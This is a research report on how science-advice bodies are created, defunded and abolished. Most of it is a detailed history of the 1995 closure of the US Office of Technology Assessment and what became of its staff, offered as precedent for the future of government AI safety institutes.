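# Abolished and Defunded Science-Advice Bodies as Precedents for AI Safety Institutes

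## What science-advice bodies are and how governments create, fund and end them

A science-advice body is a publicly funded office, council or committee whose main product is expert analysis or advice for government, not binding rules. Some keep a permanent staff that writes long reports. Others are panels of professors and company engineers who meet a few times a year. The United States has had such bodies for more than a century. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, lists the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (1915), the President's Science Advisory Committee (1956) and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (1990), among others. Governments in the United States and elsewhere have also closed many of these bodies, sometimes after decades of respected work.

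The usual argument for science-advice bodies is that politicians must decide questions they cannot judge without help. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees too often took expert advice from the scientists who had thought up a program and would spend its money. A standing advisory body gives committees another source of advice.

A science-advice body cannot give companies orders as a regulator can, or pay laboratories for work as a funding agency can, and officials are free to ignore its advice. Some bodies do more than advise. The National Science Board, which Congress created in 1950, reports to the president and Congress on science policy. It also approves the programs and awards of the National Science Foundation, a leading US funder of basic science (Michigan Public, 2026).

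AI safety institutes are newer bodies of a similar kind. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments followed. The British one, UK AISI, was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one, in the Commerce Department, started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This report calls it "the US center" throughout. The institutes produce findings rather than orders, as the older bodies did, but unlike most of them they run experiments on commercial products, which requires access that companies control.

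### Who creates a body, and who can end it

A science-advice body is most secure when it is established by statute. In the United States, the executive branch may not eliminate an agency that Congress has established, although the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) describes the case law on this as limited. Its main example is from 1973, when President Nixon sent Congress a budget with no money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency, and the head of the office then told grant recipients to start winding down. Congress had already funded the programs until that June and had required them to run until 1975. A federal court in Washington stopped the closure, holding that the head of an agency has no power to end programs that Congress has required to continue. The court said this held only in the absence of contrary legislation,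 so Congress could still close the office.

A statute can also require work without protecting the jobs of the people who now do it. Congress often assigns a duty, such as producing an annual study, to the head of a department without naming an office to perform it. The head may then give the duty to a different office.

The executive can also create bodies without a specific statute, but their legal footing is weaker. A president can set up an advisory council by executive order, and a later president can revoke the order. Department heads have set up offices that no act of Congress mentions, using their power to delegate and a general "housekeeping" statute that lets them make rules for running their departments. The Commerce Department founded the US center without a statute specific to it. A later secretary can merge, rename or close such an office, within any limits Congress has put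 on the funding. Supporters therefore often press for codification, a statute that gives legal standing to a body the executive created.

The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) describes another tool that presidents sometimes had between 1932 and 1984, the reorganization plan. Under most versions of the authority, the president sent Congress a plan for rearranging the executive branch, and it took effect unless one or both chambers voted it down, which put the burden on opponents of the change. Presidents submitted more than 100 plans, and most went into effect. Nixon used one to create the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and another to abolish the White House science office in 1973. The 1932 law forbade abolishing an agency, the 1933 law allowed it, and from 1977 no plan could abolish a program that Congress had written into statute. In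 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not block executive action by this kind of vote, and the authority lapsed the next year. A House committee approved a bill to revive it in March 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by that December.

In parliamentary systems such as Britain's and Canada's, a minister or prime minister can usually create an advisory post or council without legislation, and a successor can end it the same way. Removing a body established by an act of parliament takes another act, but a government with a majority can normally pass one. A US president is less able to count on Congress, because the president's party may not control both chambers, and even when it does, its members may not vote with the president.

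### Committees and their charters

Most outside advisory panels in the US government come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The act generally applies when the president or an agency sets up or manages a group with at least one member who is not a federal employee. It requires a fair balance of viewpoints, open meetings and public records, and leaves the final decision on any recommendation to federal officials. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) counts 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023. Statutes required 58% of them and presidential directives 3%. Agencies had set up the remaining 39% or so, known in law as discretionary committees, either on their own authority or with Congress's permission.

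Every committee needs a charter, a short document that sets out its mission and duties. It cannot meet until the agency has filed one, and the agency must file again every two years. According to *Federal Advisory Committee Charters*, guidance from the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the system, a committee generally "automatically terminates two years after its date of establishment" unless its founding statute provides otherwise. An agency can also end a discretionary committee early, and a president can end a presidential one by rescinding the order behind it. Only Congress can end a statutory committee that it has exempted from the two-year limit.

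Even an exempt committee cannot do business without a current charter, and the General Services Administration treats it as administratively inactive if it lacks one. By law, a federal official must also call each committee meeting, approve the agenda and attend. An agency that doesn't want advice from a committee it cannot abolish can therefore simply not call meetings.

### Permission and money

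Congress normally deals with a body's existence and its budget in separate laws. An authorization permits the body to exist and sets out its duties, and an appropriation lets it spend money, usually for one year. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) traces this separation to rules the House adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850, not to the Constitution.

Suppose Congress passes a law creating an Office of Flood Forecasting Advice. The law gives it a director, requires an annual report on the quality of flood models, and authorizes up to $10 million a year for five years. In the first year the appropriations committees provide $8 million, and the director hires 30 people. In the fourth year a new majority provides no money. The office still exists in law and must still publish its report, but it closes because it cannot pay its staff. Spending money that Congress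 has not appropriated is illegal, and the department may not pay the staff out of its building-repair budget.

If Congress changes its mind in the eighth year and appropriates $3 million, the work can go on without a new founding law. The five-year authorization of funds has run out, but an enacted appropriation is enough. A member of the House could have raised a point of order against the item while the bill was on the floor, but the House can waive such objections.

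The legal principle behind the invented office is that a mere failure to provide enough money does not repeal an agency's duties. Saturno cites an 1886 Supreme Court decision for this rule. The best-known real case is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an analytical agency of Congress that lost its funding in 1995 while its statute stayed in force.

The two-step process makes bodies created by the executive harder to fund. Under House precedents, an executive order alone does not count as authorization for an appropriation; a statute must authorize the money. An office inside a department can usually rely on the department's founding law, which is one reason so many new offices start inside an existing agency.

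### Five ways to end

The following actions differ in who has to take them, and even more in how hard they are to reverse. News reports tend to describe all of them as a body being "axed" or "gutted".

| Event | Who acts | What remains | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature, by a new act | Nothing in law | A new founding act |
| Defunding | The legislature, by giving no money | The founding law and its duties | An appropriation, then hiring |
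| Dissolution by the executive | A president, minister or agency head | Nothing, unless a statute stands behind the body | A new order, decision or charter |
| Dismissal of members | Usually whoever appoints them | The body, with empty seats | New appointments |
| Shrinkage or loss of function | Usually the parent department | The name and perhaps some staff | People, money and the old assignment |

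Dissolution by the executive has recently been the most common way for science-advice bodies to end in the United States. According to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, the Department of Health and Human Services disbanded 77 advisory boards in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, after ending two in fiscal year 2024. An agency can charter a new committee, but it must show why the committee is essential and why nobody else could do the work. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*, the law professor Glen Staszewski said that rebuilding the lost panels would take a great deal of time and effort.

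When only Congress can abolish a body, a president can still act against it by dismissing its members. On April 24, 2026, all 22 members of the National Science Board received emails ending their appointments immediately, though the board itself continued to exist in law. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reported that the members were given no explanation. The White House later said that a 2021 Supreme Court decision raised doubts about whether appointees not confirmed by the Senate may exercise the board's powers, and that it wanted to work with Congress to update the statute.

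Fixed terms protect members less than they once might have. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that President Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The case concerned a regulator rather than an advisory board, but if Congress cannot protect regulatory commissioners from being fired without cause, it is hard to see how it could protect advisers inside the executive branch.

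An appointing official can also replace the advisers they dismiss. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security removed the members of about a dozen panels and appointed a new set of members to one of them.

Shrinkage is the hardest kind of ending to prove or put a date on. A committee may stop meeting, or an office may lose its best people and its main task, while the body still formally exists. Official lists of terminated bodies miss such cases. An office's name is weak evidence of whether its work continues, because a department can rename the office without changing its work or remove the work and keep the name.

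### What the staff can fall back on

When a body closes, what happens to its staff depends heavily on their terms of employment. In the US executive branch, career employees in the competitive civil service have the strongest position. Once past probation, they can normally appeal a dismissal, and an agency that cuts posts must rank staff by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance. A long-serving analyst may therefore have a claim to another job in the same department. New employees usually serve a probationary period, typically a year, during which they are much easier to dismiss and have narrow appeal rights, so the first year at a new institute is the riskiest, even in a nominally permanent post.

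Agencies fill many specialist jobs through the excepted service, which lets them hire outside the ordinary competition. This helps an office hire machine-learning engineers quickly, but many of these employees wait two years for full appeal rights and cannot always transfer into a competitive post. A term appointment has a fixed end date, so an agency can remove someone by letting the appointment expire. People on secondment from a university, a company or another department are often safer than either group, because their home employer still holds a job for them.

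Members of advisory committees have the least to lose financially. Many serve as special government employees, who do temporary work, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Others represent an industry or group and are not government employees. Bloomberg Law reports that members who receive a stipend typically get $200 a day. Those who are dismissed lose influence and perhaps some standing, but rarely their livelihood.

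In Britain, by contrast, permanent civil servants work for a department, so closing a unit inside it does not by itself end their employment. The department would ordinarily look for other posts before making anyone redundant.

These protections help little when a whole government is shrinking, because the other posts are disappearing too. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* (2026) reports 2,313,216 federal employees in September 2024 and 2,084,618 in January 2026, a fall of 9.9%.

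### How far precedent can be trusted

The well-documented closures number about a dozen at most, and they are not a random sample. A dramatic closure leaves hearings, newspaper stories and bitter memoirs, whereas a council that operates for 40 years leaves mainly its annual reports. Anyone who reads only about the closures will therefore overestimate how often governments close science-advice bodies.

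Bloomberg Law's analysis found that from 1997 onward the US government ended an average of 39 advisory committees a year, about 4% of the roughly 1,000 in existence, and created 47. In fiscal year 2025 it ended roughly 160, or about 15%. Most of those terminations followed from one administration's decisions over a few months, so as evidence of why governments close such bodies, they count as something closer to one case than 160.

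Terminating a committee also does not always end its work. The National Institutes of Health dissolved more than two dozen boards that reviewed grant applications and passed much of their work to ad hoc panels. Something similar may have happened in the 1990s, after President Clinton ordered agencies to cut a third of their discretionary committees. Stuessy and Marchsteiner report that the number of committees fell by a third, but the average committee grew and costs rose. Congressional auditors thought this might reflect mergers.

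AI safety institutes pose a further difficulty because they are new. The oldest is three years old, while OTA ran for more than two decades before Congress stopped funding it.

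## Why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995

Congress created OTA in October 1972 because many of its members felt outmatched by the executive branch. Federal agencies made most of the proposals for new technology and supplied most of the experts who testified about them. The Congressional Research Service quotes Representative Charles Mosher telling the House that year that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The founding act gave OTA the job of telling Congress early about a technology's likely benefits and harms. Several European countries copied the agency. Former OTA staff and the members who voted to close it still give different reasons for its closure in 1995.

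### How OTA worked

A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party in each chamber, governed the Office of Technology Assessment. The board appointed the director, who served as a non-voting member, and its chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. According to the agency's final *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), the board decided whether each study could go ahead and reviewed every report before release.

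A committee's chair or senior minority member could request a study, and in practice the two usually asked together. The board and the director could also propose work, but an ordinary member of Congress could not order a study.

Most assessments took one to two years. A small team worked with contractors and a panel of outside experts and stakeholders. In the early years contractors wrote much of the text, but congressional staff found it too technical, so OTA's own analysts took over the writing. The reports set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. In Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, former OTA assistant director Peter Blair says that the first assessment did make recommendations and that OTA came to see this as a mistake.

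Some of this work had visible effects. When Congress was considering more competition in the electricity industry, many utilities warned that the system would fail. OTA found that competition was technically workable if Congress introduced it carefully. During the Clean Air Act debates of the late 1980s, OTA staff calculated for both sides of the committees how a proposed clause would affect a particular state. Representative James Walsh said that an OTA study of the Social Security Administration's plan to buy computers had helped save $368 million.

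Sources disagree about how many people worked at OTA. The law capped it at 143 employees from fiscal year 1985 to 1995, yet federal budget documents list 193 for 1992, 210 for 1993 and 197 for 1994. The Congressional Research Service suggests that OTA may have begun counting contractors in 1992. Blair also remembers a permanent core of "140-odd", so the usual figure of 190 or 200 probably means about 140 employees and 50 contractors. The budget figures are easier to reconcile, because Congress took back some of the money. *On the Edge* (1995), from the American Institute of Physics newsletter FYI: Science Policy News, gives OTA's 1995 budget as $21.97 million, and Congress later withdrew $0.7 million, leaving about $21.3 million.

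### From the caucus vote to the closure

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994. In December the Senate Republican caucus voted to recommend ending OTA. Senator Connie Mack of Florida, who had written the recommendation with Senator Pete Domenici, then became chair of the appropriations subcommittee that handles Congress's own budget. The leadership wanted to cut $200 million from that $2.4 billion budget. It chose to decide OTA's future through the budget rather than in the committees responsible for the agency's statute.

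Mack held a hearing on May 26, 1995. Two Republican senators, Orrin Hatch and Charles Grassley, spoke for OTA, as did the Democrat Edward Kennedy. *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (FYI: Science Policy News, 1995) reported that Mack praised the agency's work but objected that other bodies did some of the same research and that OTA studied subjects that were not really about technology. At the same hearing, the head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, accepted a 25% cut and asked only for two years to make it. OTA's director, Roger Herdman, also offered to take a cut. Mack said afterward that he had heard nothing to change his mind.

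On June 8 the House subcommittee voted to eliminate OTA, but the full House later voted to keep it. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, and Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who was due to chair OTA's board, proposed moving the agency into the Library of Congress with a budget of $15 million a year. FYI: Science Policy News' *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) describes three votes on the plan in two days. The House first adopted Houghton's version of the amendment, 228–201. It then voted 213–214 against adding the amendment to the bill, after the presiding officer closed the voting while two supporters were still coming down the aisle. Following an uproar, Republican leaders agreed to repeat that vote, and on June 22 the House approved the transfer, 220–204. The Congressional Research Service's history treats the amendment as having failed, but the official transcript,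 the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), lists the 220 members who voted for it.

The victory turned the Library of Congress, which was supposed to take OTA in, against the rescue plan. The House Rules Committee would allow only amendments that added nothing to the bill's total, so the sponsors took $16.5 million from the Library and promised to restore it later. The Librarian of Congress did not trust the promise and began advising members to vote no.

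In the Senate, Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, and Ted Stevens, a Republican, also tried in committee to fund OTA by taking 1% from each of the other congressional support agencies. The Library again objected, and the attempt failed. On the Senate floor on July 20, Hollings proposed giving OTA $15 million and eventually merging it with GAO and the Government Printing Office. Mack moved to table the amendment, which kills it without a direct vote, and won 54–45.

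The vote crossed party lines, according to the Congressional Record (1995). Ten Democrats joined 44 Republicans in voting to table, while ten Republicans and 35 Democrats voted against. The motion would have failed if five of those ten Democrats had opposed it. One of them, Harry Reid of Nevada, called OTA "a luxury". The final negotiators shared that view, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report by COSSA, an association of social-science societies.

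A conference of members from both chambers met on July 27 to reconcile the two bills. Ron Packard, the California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee, offered to accept the Senate's position, although the House had voted the other way. Fazio moved to fund OTA without taking money from the Library, but the motion failed on a tie vote.

The conference bill provided $3.615 million for the "orderly closure" of OTA and let the agency keep $2.5 million of its 1995 funds. The bill allowed a closing staff of 17 and severance pay for everyone else. President Clinton had threatened a veto only because he did not want Congress to settle its own budget before everyone else's. OTA's last working day was Friday, September 29. The fiscal year ended the next day, which probably explains why some accounts give September 30 as the closure date.

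Because the 1972 act stayed in force, Congress could revive OTA with an appropriation and a new board.

### The value of closing a whole agency

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) accounted for about 0.9% of the legislative branch's budget, so closing it would barely reduce the federal deficit. Its defenders concluded that the cut was symbolic. OTA described itself as a symbol of the leadership's ability to eliminate an agency along with its function and cost, and Blair agrees. Republicans had campaigned on the Contract with America, and they could now say they had abolished an entire agency, a more impressive claim than having trimmed several.

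The final bill mostly supports this explanation. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 1854, Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that when Packard presented the bill to the House in September, he listed OTA as a $22 million saving within a total cut of $205.7 million. The bill was $114.7 million below the ceiling Congress had set for itself, so Congress could have kept OTA on $15 million and still had about $100 million to spare. Keeping OTA, with no closing costs to pay, would have reduced the total cut to roughly $194 million, short of the $200 million the leadership had also promised. But it would not have been hard to find another $6 million in a $2.2 billion bill if the leadership had wanted to.

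Symbolism cannot explain why Congress closed OTA rather than another small body. The same bill cut GAO's budget by $75 million, more than three times OTA's whole budget, but GAO survived. The Congressional Budget Office got an extra $1.1 million and 13 more posts to estimate costs under the unfunded mandates law that the new majority had just passed. Mack had also proposed abolishing the Joint Economic Committee, which survived because House appropriators wanted to keep it. So the new majority was willing to pay for analysis it could use. The new majority also defunded a small legal-reform agency in the executive branch that year.

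### Slow, and doing other agencies' work

Critics most often complained that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, praised some of its long-term studies but said that reports too often arrived after Congress had already decided. Herdman, who defended OTA, admitted that reports sometimes came after the legislation, but said that its analysts would testify or write interim papers when a committee asked. They testified 38 times in 1994. George Brown, a Democrat on OTA's board, answered that Congress had founded OTA to study complicated questions thoroughly, which takes a long time.

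The delay was a weakness, and much of it came from OTA's design. Outside panels, peer review and board approval made the reports trustworthy but took time. But OTA had been slow for years while Congress kept raising its budget, and in its early years some critics had complained that it produced too many short analyses. Slowness therefore doesn't explain why Congress closed it in 1995, though it may explain why OTA had fewer grateful users than it needed that year.

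The charge that OTA duplicated other agencies' work was also old. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat who held the post Mack later held, said he kept hearing it from colleagues. Packard made it his main argument in 1995. He said that the Congressional Research Service had a science division, that GAO had technical staff, and that Congress could also turn to the National Academy of Sciences or hire private contractors. Mack pointed to an OTA report on estimates of national health spending and said it had little to do with technology.

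He also complained that OTA had never studied the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator and perhaps the most contested science project of those years. Hollings reasonably replied that a committee had to request a study, and that the chairs of the relevant committees already favored the collider and did not want it studied (Congressional Record, 1995). Still, the exchange does OTA little credit, because an agency that takes requests only from committee leaders may never examine the projects those leaders like best.

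The Senate Appropriations Committee, which wanted OTA closed, unintentionally gave the best reply to the charge of duplication. It declined to move OTA's functions into the Congressional Research Service because, it wrote, the two had "quite different" purposes, methods and governance, and a merger would do the Service substantial harm. If that was so, the Service could not simply take over OTA's work. GAO, the other agency proposed to take it over, was about to lose a quarter of its budget.

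Defenders also argued that other sources did not offer the same kind of advice. Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* quotes Herdman's warning that advice from the executive branch or private groups would reflect their own agendas. Carnegie Mellon professor Jon Peha later pointed out that the National Academies usually bring experts together to agree on a recommendation, while many members of Congress want to see their options and decide for themselves. Newt Gingrich, who was Speaker of the House in 1995, thought members could simply talk to scientists. Blair answers that members already get plenty of advice from scientists but lack someone independent to judge how good it is.

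The argument that the OTA duplicated other bodies' work was partly right about subjects, since others also wrote about health costs and energy. But no other body combined a permanent technical staff, outside panels and a bipartisan board, so the argument was mostly wrong about method.

### Bias and the missile-defense reports

Some conservatives had distrusted OTA from early on. In the 1980 book *Fat City*, the journalist Donald Lambro accused it of producing studies that matched the views of Senator Kennedy, a founding member of its board. The worst quarrel was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 OTA published a background paper on it by Ashton Carter, then a professor and later Secretary of Defense. Blair describes whether the system would work as a narrow technical question, and says the evidence at the time was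 fairly clear that it would not work as first envisioned. OTA's two full assessments, in 1985 and 1988, were also critical.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked the 1984 paper within months. It praised OTA's quality control in general but alleged that at least one division had put discrediting the missile shield ahead of objective analysis. It also alleged that the paper disclosed sensitive information. Experts from the missile-defense office and Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the paper's technical accuracy. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that the three were unsympathetic to missile defense. Senator Jesse Helms was still calling OTA's work on missile defense "pernicious and distorted" in 1988.

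Blair, who was there, thinks this quarrel was not the most significant factor in the agency's closure in 1995, and several facts support his view. The last of the reports had come out seven years earlier. Mack, who led the effort to close OTA, said publicly that he had no complaint about the quality of its work. Curt Weldon, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on military research, told colleagues that OTA studies had helped to justify an $800 million increase for missile defense that same month. Hatch, Grassley and Stevens, none of them liberals, also fought for the agency.

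Still, the public debate may understate how much the suspicion of bias mattered. Critics could complain about duplication without offending anyone, but accusing OTA of bias would have insulted the Republicans on its board. Helms voted to table the Hollings amendment. Packard said Gingrich strongly opposed the House rescue, and Gingrich has called OTA a bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, a journal of technology and politics, said Republicans opposed reviving OTA mainly because they believed it had been biased. The missile-defense reports probably did not start the campaign against OTA, but they may have made some senior Republicans unwilling to stop it.

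Gibbons gave nearly the same explanation from OTA's side. In 2005 he warned that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies "repeatedly prove inconvenient to vested political interests". The missile-defense papers are the obvious example, because critics saw bias in findings that Gibbons would have called inconvenient. Both explanations of the 1995 closure have the same weakness, which is that nobody has identified a particular finding that moved Mack or Packard to act. Blair thinks Gibbons's warning applies better to today's Congress than to the Congress of 1995.

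### A narrow base of support

Blair puts more weight on OTA's customers, who were the leaders of committees. By the 1980s many members of its board chaired committees themselves, and they guarded their control over the agency's time. When Russell Peterson, the second director, drew up a list of long-range priorities, the board resisted because work on the list would have displaced studies that committees wanted. Close ties to committee chairs did help OTA, which never needed its own subpoena power because a friendly chair could issue a subpoena on its behalf. But ordinary members saw little of the agency beyond an occasional one-page summary.

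The 1994 election removed many of those patrons at once, because every Democratic chair lost the post. Blair recalls that a third of Congress was new and that the newcomers neither knew what OTA was nor cared. A third seems high for one election; in the House it was closer to a fifth. The board was also weaker than it looked. The Congressional Research Service notes that the House never formally appointed its six board members for the new Congress, so Houghton led OTA's defense as a chair who had not officially taken office.

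The House roll call offers a rough test of this explanation. About 30 Republicans voted on June 22 to keep OTA, but only three of them were among the more than 70 Republicans first elected in 1994. Longer-serving Republicans were several times as likely to support the agency. This fits Blair's account well but doesn't prove it, because the newcomers were also more conservative and more loyal to Gingrich, and might have voted the same way even if they had been familiar with OTA's work.

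A narrow base of support also does not fully explain the closure, because a majority of the whole House voted for OTA. Those members did not care enough to impose political consequences on the leadership for ignoring them. The magazine *Congressional Quarterly* had predicted this in February, when it wrote that OTA had no large constituency to protect it and was therefore "an easy kill".

### Neutrality as a survival strategy

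In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that OTA, working in a partisan Congress, became careful not to take sides as a strategy for survival. A president's adviser has one boss and gains by being loyal, but OTA had hundreds of bosses, in two parties and two chambers, and any large group it offended might try to cut its budget. Its safest course was to be useful to all of them and recommend nothing.

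This strategy worked for two decades, but its weakness became clear in 1995. If an agency favors no party, closing it is not a defeat for any party. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, reported shortly before OTA closed that some supporters blamed its careful 1972 design for keeping it away from most members and leaving it without champions. Gibbons, by then President Clinton's science adviser, said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one."

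Neutrality alone does not seem to explain OTA's closure, because the Congressional Research Service was just as neutral and GAO also claimed to be, yet both survived. The Service answers questions from any member, so even a newcomer has a reason to value it. OTA's trouble in 1995 seems to have come from serving both parties but only their senior members. A partisan OTA would hardly have done better, since it would have been aligned with the Democrats, who had just lost power.

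OTA's neutrality also nearly saved it. Although the Republican leadership wanted to close the agency, its neutrality earned it Republican defenders, who helped it win in the House and force a tie in the conference. Historians can say with some confidence why OTA was vulnerable in 1995, but its closure was not inevitable. The margin was so small that a subcommittee chair other than Mack, a Librarian who kept quiet, or a rule that let Fazio and Houghton use money the bill had left unspent could have changed the outcome.

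## What happened to the Office of Technology Assessment's staff

A tied vote in conference ended OTA's last real chance of survival on July 27, 1995. Its employees had faced the threat of closure for almost eight months and had nine weeks left. Most spent those weeks finishing reports, then left with up to 60 days' pay and no special claim on another federal job. OTA's managers wrote a few months later that the staff had generally found good positions. The careers on public record are consistent with this, but there are very few of them, and most belong to senior staff.

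### The last ten months

The staff had already been through two years of upheaval. John Gibbons left the director's office for the White House in 1993. A year later, Reppert's *Internal Problems Confront OTA In Wake Of John Gibbons's Move* described a difficult period of reorganization and cost-cutting. Under the new director, Roger Herdman, OTA reduced its nine research programs to six and eliminated 35 to 40% of its senior management posts, which it said would save about $1.3 million a year. In the fall of 1994, analysts were still getting used to new ways of tracking projects and reviewing each other's drafts. After the November election, they began asking the incoming Republican chairs what studies they wanted. In December, the Senate Republican caucus voted to recommend closing the agency.

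The Office of Technology Assessment's final annual report describes the next ten months as a time of "nearly physical" uncertainty. Staff alternated between expecting OTA to close and expecting it to survive with 20 to 50% less money and far fewer people. Many of them would lose their jobs even if it survived, so a cautious analyst had reason to start looking for work in January. Most stayed anyway, and a week before OTA closed, Leary reported that some of the 130 professionals had gone to other jobs but that the rest were still finishing studies while they packed boxes and sent out résumés.

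The staff finished a record 61 reports that fiscal year, compared with about 50 in a normal one. That total is good evidence of how hard they worked, but weaker evidence of how much full-scale analysis they produced. The annual report lists 26 of the 61 as full assessments and 35 as background papers, which were usually narrower. For example, OTA had planned a major study of fish farming but delivered two background papers on it. Other projects kept their original scope because people worked "many many extra hours", and some came out as photocopies because there was no time to print them. OTA also dropped several projects, which are not included in the count.

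Committees requested few new projects that year, all of them short, so analysts who finished a study had little new work to start. According to the annual report, nobody abandoned unfinished work or attacked Congress in the press. The agency's managers wrote the report and clearly wanted to honor their staff, but they also recorded a good deal of frustration. People who had spent years taking care to serve both parties could not understand why Congress was closing the agency.

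### Two months' pay

Congress set the severance terms in *Public Law 104-53* (1995). Employees who lost their jobs in the closure could keep drawing their salaries for 60 calendar days or until they found other work, whichever came first. They needed at least 183 days of employment, so anyone who had joined after about the end of March 1995 did not qualify. The paid days counted as federal service for retirement, leave, and health and life insurance. To claim the money, former employees only had to state in writing that they had not been working.

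This was closer to short-term unemployment insurance than to a lump sum. An analyst who started a new job on October 10 would have received about ten days' pay, while one who found a job in August and left early would have received none. The terms favored people who stayed to the end, and OTA credited the arrangement with keeping staff at work. It also thanked Senator Mack for providing the money.

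The law containing the severance provision did not take effect until November 19, 51 days after OTA's last working day, because of the wider budget dispute with President Clinton. For someone who left on September 29, the 60-day severance period ended on November 28. Staff had known since the summer what Congress intended to pay them, but the provision was not yet law for most of that period.

The closing staff of up to 17 settled the personnel and financial records, paid the last invoices, sent out 16 late reports and prepared the archive. According to the Computing Research Association's notice *OTA closes after 24 years* (1995), someone would answer OTA's telephone until January 31, 1996. Clyde Behney, one of the two assistant directors, stayed with the closing staff and was still working in November 1995, when a government shutdown sent some 800,000 other federal employees home.

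### George Brown's complaint

On OTA's last day, Representative George Brown told the House that Congress had treated the staff poorly. He said they could not use the Ramspeck provisions to move into civil-service jobs and "do not even have active civil service status."

The Ramspeck provisions, which dated from a 1940 law, let certain congressional employees who had lost their jobs through no fault of their own enter the permanent civil service without competing against outside applicants. Aides to Democratic committee chairs who lost their jobs because of the same election could often use this route. The provisions covered people on the House and Senate payrolls. OTA's staff did not qualify, probably because the agency's director hired them and set their pay.

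Agencies open many vacancies only to people who already have civil-service status, which OTA staff lacked. A physicist with 15 years at OTA would have had to apply to the Department of Energy as a member of the public. The federal government was also cutting its workforce at the time. The General Accounting Office, where an OTA analyst's experience would have been most useful, was facing deep cuts.

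OTA's staff had never had much job security. Peter Blair, an assistant director at OTA, told Statecraft that they were "basically at-will employees", like the personal staff of a member of Congress, while the other congressional support agencies had developed something closer to a civil service. Blair thinks at-will employment was good for the agency because it could change its staff as its subjects changed, but he admits it was hard on people whose subjects went out of favor. It also meant that in 1995 the whole staff could lose their jobs with no right to a post elsewhere.

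The law that closed OTA put the office's computers, library and photocopiers under the Architect of the Capitol, who was to transfer them to other congressional agencies that asked for them, but it made no similar arrangement for analysts.

### Who was looking for work

Judging by their credentials, the staff were highly employable. *The OTA Legacy*, written by the Office of Technology Assessment and published with its archive, puts the staff at about 200, two-thirds of them professional researchers. Of the researchers, 88% had advanced degrees and 58% (roughly 75 to 80 people) had doctorates, mainly in the physical, life and social sciences, economics and engineering.

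About 40% of the researchers, or around 50 people, held temporary appointments, because OTA recruited specialists for particular studies. Together with the permanent core of 143, they made up nearly the whole staff, so the extra 50 in the budget figures look more like temporary employees than outside contractors. The closure ended what might have been a career for permanent analysts, while temporary analysts, who had always expected to leave when their study ended, lost the rest of their appointment and perhaps the chance of another.

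The work had also put OTA's staff in touch with possible employers. Each year, nearly 5,000 outside experts and stakeholders from universities, companies, state governments and pressure groups took part in its panels and workshops. An analyst who had run two or three assessments would have known many of the people who hired in that field. These contacts plausibly explain OTA's later claim that working there had been very good for career prospects, although nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

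The remaining third of the staff had fewer of these advantages. The 1995 staff list includes secretaries, accounting technicians, librarians, graphic designers, a nurse and a courier. Many of their skills were easier to take to another employer than a specialty in nuclear safeguards, but they could not rely on a doctorate and a list of published reports. Brown's complaint about status applied to them too, and may have mattered more because government offices in Washington employed so many clerical workers.

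### Where they went

Nobody appears to have published a count of where OTA's staff went. The best source for one would be the directories of xOTA, an alumni network that former employees set up within a year of the closure. According to a notice from the Office of Technology Assessment (1996), xOTA was meant to maintain a personal and professional network and preserve the memory of how OTA worked. It first produced a directory for all former employees, and it planned annual updates, a newsletter and a website. A full set of directories would show where people had moved, at least among those who replied, but not necessarily who had spent the winter after the closure out of work.

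The only general statement about what happened to OTA's staff comes from the agency's final annual report, dated March 1996. It said that staff members had "in general" found new employment in good positions, but it gave no numbers, and the agency had good reason to be generous to its staff and itself. The report also said that some people were still looking for work, and that there was "some correlation" between how long they were taking and how long they had put off their search to finish their reports. This admission is more believable than the praise because it did the agency no credit.

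The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, thanked three people on OTA's 1995 staff list for reviewing a later report on technology assessment, and gave their new affiliations. NNCTA, a network of researchers who study critical technologies, published a short biography of John Alic, and Blair described his own career to Statecraft.

| Person | Post at OTA in 1995 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
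| Peter Blair | Assistant director | A few years at Sigma Xi, a scientific honor society, and 20 years at the National Academies |
| John Alic | Senior associate | Research and writing on technology policy, still publishing in 2023 |
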